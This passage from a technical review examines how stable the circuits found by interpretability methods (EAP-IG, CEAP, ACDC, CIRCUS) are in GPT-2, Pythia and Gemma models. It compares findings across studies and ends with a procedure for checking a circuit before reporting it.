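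Varying several choices together for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. About half of the 464 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and very few appeared in more than 80 percent (seven according to the text, four according to the published list). The two most frequent edges ran from MLP 10 to the output (92 percent of circuits) and from MLP 9 to MLP 10 (89 percent). Hanna and colleagues had already found both layers important by path patching. So even a very unstable set of circuits can contain a few edges that almost every analysis finds.

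### Better scores for the same prompts

The scoring method causes part of the instability. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this part with CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. A simplified version of the example in their proof shows how EAP-IG can rank two edges wrongly.

Divide the path between the two prompts into three equal stretches. One sender's output rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over these stretches, and the model's output responds to it at rates of 1, 0 and 1. Its real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise, 5/3, by the average rate, 2/3, and gets 10/9. Another sender rises by 3 in total, and the output responds at a constant rate of 1/3, so its real effect and its EAP-IG score are both 1. EAP-IG puts the weaker sender first, while CEAP gives the exact effects and the right order. (The paper's scores are three times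 as large, which doesn't change the order.)

To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They did this for two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, at many circuit sizes and separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more. Both methods used 200 steps, so the gain isn't due to EAP-IG taking too few. The evidence that CEAP is more stable is only experimental, because the proof concerns the ranking of edges on one pair of prompts and doesn't explain why the ranking should vary less between samples.

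### Sentence templates that use different circuits

More prompts and better scores can't help if the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. In the four-prompt example, edge X is very important on prompts 1 and 2 and nearly irrelevant on prompts 3 and 4, so its mean of 0.5 doesn't describe either pair. Similarly, if the model uses a different set of 100 edges for each of two templates, and all 200 edges have similar average scores, a 100-edge circuit from the pooled data will contain about half of each set and may perform neither task properly.

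Wu and colleagues looked for such mixtures by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The circuits for name completion also differed between templates, in line with the two groups that Franco and colleagues found with another method.

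The two groups may reflect where each agreement template places the changed noun. In some templates, such as "The teachers the parent", the counterfactual changes the last word, where the model predicts the verb, so no attention head has to move the noun's number. In others, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", the changed noun comes much earlier, so heads have to move its number to the end. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would make a nearly complete change of edges unsurprising.

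They tested whether a circuit found on one of these prompts works on the other. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. On the "teachers" prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. The prompt's own circuit kept 7 points of this lead, but with the circuit from the "senators" prompt, the wrong form led by 22 points. The "teachers" circuit worked much better on the "senators" prompt, keeping 26 points of a 35-point lead. This single pair of prompts was chosen to show that transfer can fail, so it doesn't show how often transfer fails.

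Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. But they list 30 agreement templates, and the circuits formed only two clear groups, so there may be far fewer mechanisms than phrasings.

Making a model sparser did not make its circuits for different templates overlap more. Wu and colleagues compared a model in which training had set most weights to zero with a dense model of similar quality. The task was to close a quotation in Python code with the right mark. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one.

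### Different edges, perhaps the same computation

A low Jaccard index shows only that two searches kept different edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such circuits can still carry out the same computation. In their pure copying task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten distractors, then the same five words again, and should predict the target. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

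Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-410m, the mean Jaccard indices were 0.446 and 0.430. To test whether this difference meant that the model copies rare and common words in different ways, the researchers started from the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The average gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the added edges' own condition, depending on the model, so these edges were largely not specific to the condition they came from. The edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.

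Only 1 to 2 percent of the edges found in just one condition appeared in all three samples, compared with 57 to 82 percent of the edges common to every condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore think ACDC picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. This fits the earlier example in which either of two inputs is enough and ACDC keeps whichever one it tests last.

The tests can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the same procedure found differences in both the edges and what those edges did.

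In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words scored 92 percent on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 72 percent on rarer ones, which fits the single-mechanism view less well. The researchers attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a smaller repetition with subject-verb agreement, the gap was reversed in four of the five models. The method also assigns each edge one score for all token positions, so it would miss an edge whose role varies by position.

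These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. Changing a sentence's words but not its structure may not change the computation, whereas changing the structure can alter which information has to move where. In either case, the useful evidence comes from running the circuit found on one group of prompts on the other group, since overlap between the two circuits isn't enough to show whether the computation is the same.

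Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that in models larger than Pythia-160m, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent. This is further reason to suspect that some of the unstable circuits in the bootstrap study were too small to perform the task.

### How much depends on the analyst

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested on a much larger scale how analysts' choices affect the circuit they find, using name completion in GPT-2 small. Mahale wanted to know whether a circuit could serve as technical documentation under the EU AI Act. Such documentation would be of little use if two competent analysts reached opposite conclusions. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and tried combinations of different scoring methods, replacement values, counterfactual prompts, evaluation metrics, cut-offs,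 prompt wordings and prompt samples. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. These circuits overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04 between pairs.

A fixed rule then used each circuit to classify the behaviour as depending mainly on early, middle or late layers. The result was early for 48 percent of circuits, late for 44 percent and middle for the rest. The classifications from two randomly chosen circuits differed 57 percent of the time. When both circuits had the same number of edges, they differed 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random sets of edges of the same size.

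The 27 percent is an average over very different cases. More than half of the same-size pairs in the published counts are pairs of 10-edge circuits, and more than a third are pairs of 10,000-edge circuits. Mahale gives results by size for a slightly more detailed statement. On that statement, the 10-edge circuits disagreed 45 percent of the time and the 10,000-edge circuits never disagreed. But a 10,000-edge circuit contains almost a third of the model's edges, so this agreement is weak evidence of where the behaviour is located. Across all sizes up to 2,000 edges, the disagreement rate was 45 percent.

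The evaluation metric mattered most. Holding it constant lowered disagreement on the more detailed statement from 73 to 59 percent, while holding the sample of prompts constant lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. This can be consistent with the bootstrap results, because resampling can replace many edges without moving most of the circuit from early to late layers.

Mahale also argues that these circuits do different things, contrary to the view of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The evidence is a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015, which measures how often two circuits are right on the same prompts beyond what chance would produce. However, the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, so their answers should not agree beyond chance. The best circuits were right about 95 percent of the time, and a low kappa there means only that their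 few errors fell on different prompts. A transfer test like the one on copying would be better evidence. The study also covers only one model and task, and Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not yet done so.

Parekh's method, CIRCUS, prunes one attribution graph under several settings and scores each edge by the share of settings in which it survives. The settings must not be nested. If each stricter setting keeps only a subset of the edges that a looser one keeps, the edges that survive every setting are just those of the strictest one. This happened with an early set of three settings, where 625 edges survived all three.

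A grid of 25 settings, combining five node cut-offs with five edge cut-offs, gave a smaller core. Parekh resampled the settings and found between 180 and 265 surviving edges in 95 percent of cases. A resample usually omits some settings, so it keeps at least as many edges as the full grid, which means that at most about 180 edges survive all 25 settings. These edges carried about 70 times as much influence on average as edges that survived only one setting. With nine settings that were not nested, two circuits for Gemma-2-2B had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33. All of these results concern a single graph for a single prompt, so an edge that survives every setting may still disappear when the prompt changes.

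### Checking a circuit before reporting it

The evidence supports the following procedure.

1. Find circuits for single prompts, or at least for single templates, and check whether they form groups. Analyse clearly separate groups separately.
2. Draw at least 100 bootstrap samples of prompts within each group and repeat the whole selection, including the cut-off. With EAP, EAP-IG or CEAP this takes no further runs of the model, because the researcher can save each prompt's scores and average them again. ACDC has to run again each time.
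3. Report how often each edge appears, as well as the mean Jaccard index. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in most of their repeated extractions, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.
4. Repeat the search with another counterfactual prompt, another metric and another cut-off, changing one at a time. List the edges that appear only under particular choices.
5. Test the circuit on prompts that played no part in finding it, including new templates, and run each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts. Corrupt every edge outside the circuit. Leaving all the outgoing edges of the chosen components intact raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in the copying study.

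An edge that appears in only half of the samples may still be real. If two edges carry the same information, a search may keep one in half of the samples and the other in the rest. To check for this, researchers can look for pairs in which the search usually keeps exactly one edge, then corrupt both edges at once.

In the last step, researchers often score the circuit by dividing its effect by the full model's effect on each prompt and averaging the ratios. This score can mislead when the full model's effect is near zero. Suppose the full model's effects on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.3. The ratios are 0.9 and 3, so the circuit looks very inaccurate on the second prompt, even though its absolute error is smaller there. Wu and colleagues found that such near-zero effects caused most of the extreme scores in their data, and they recommend dividing the circuit's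 total effect by the full model's total effect, which gives 3.9/4.1, or 0.95. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a total, as they do in this example, so the researcher should also report the average absolute error per prompt, which is 0.3.
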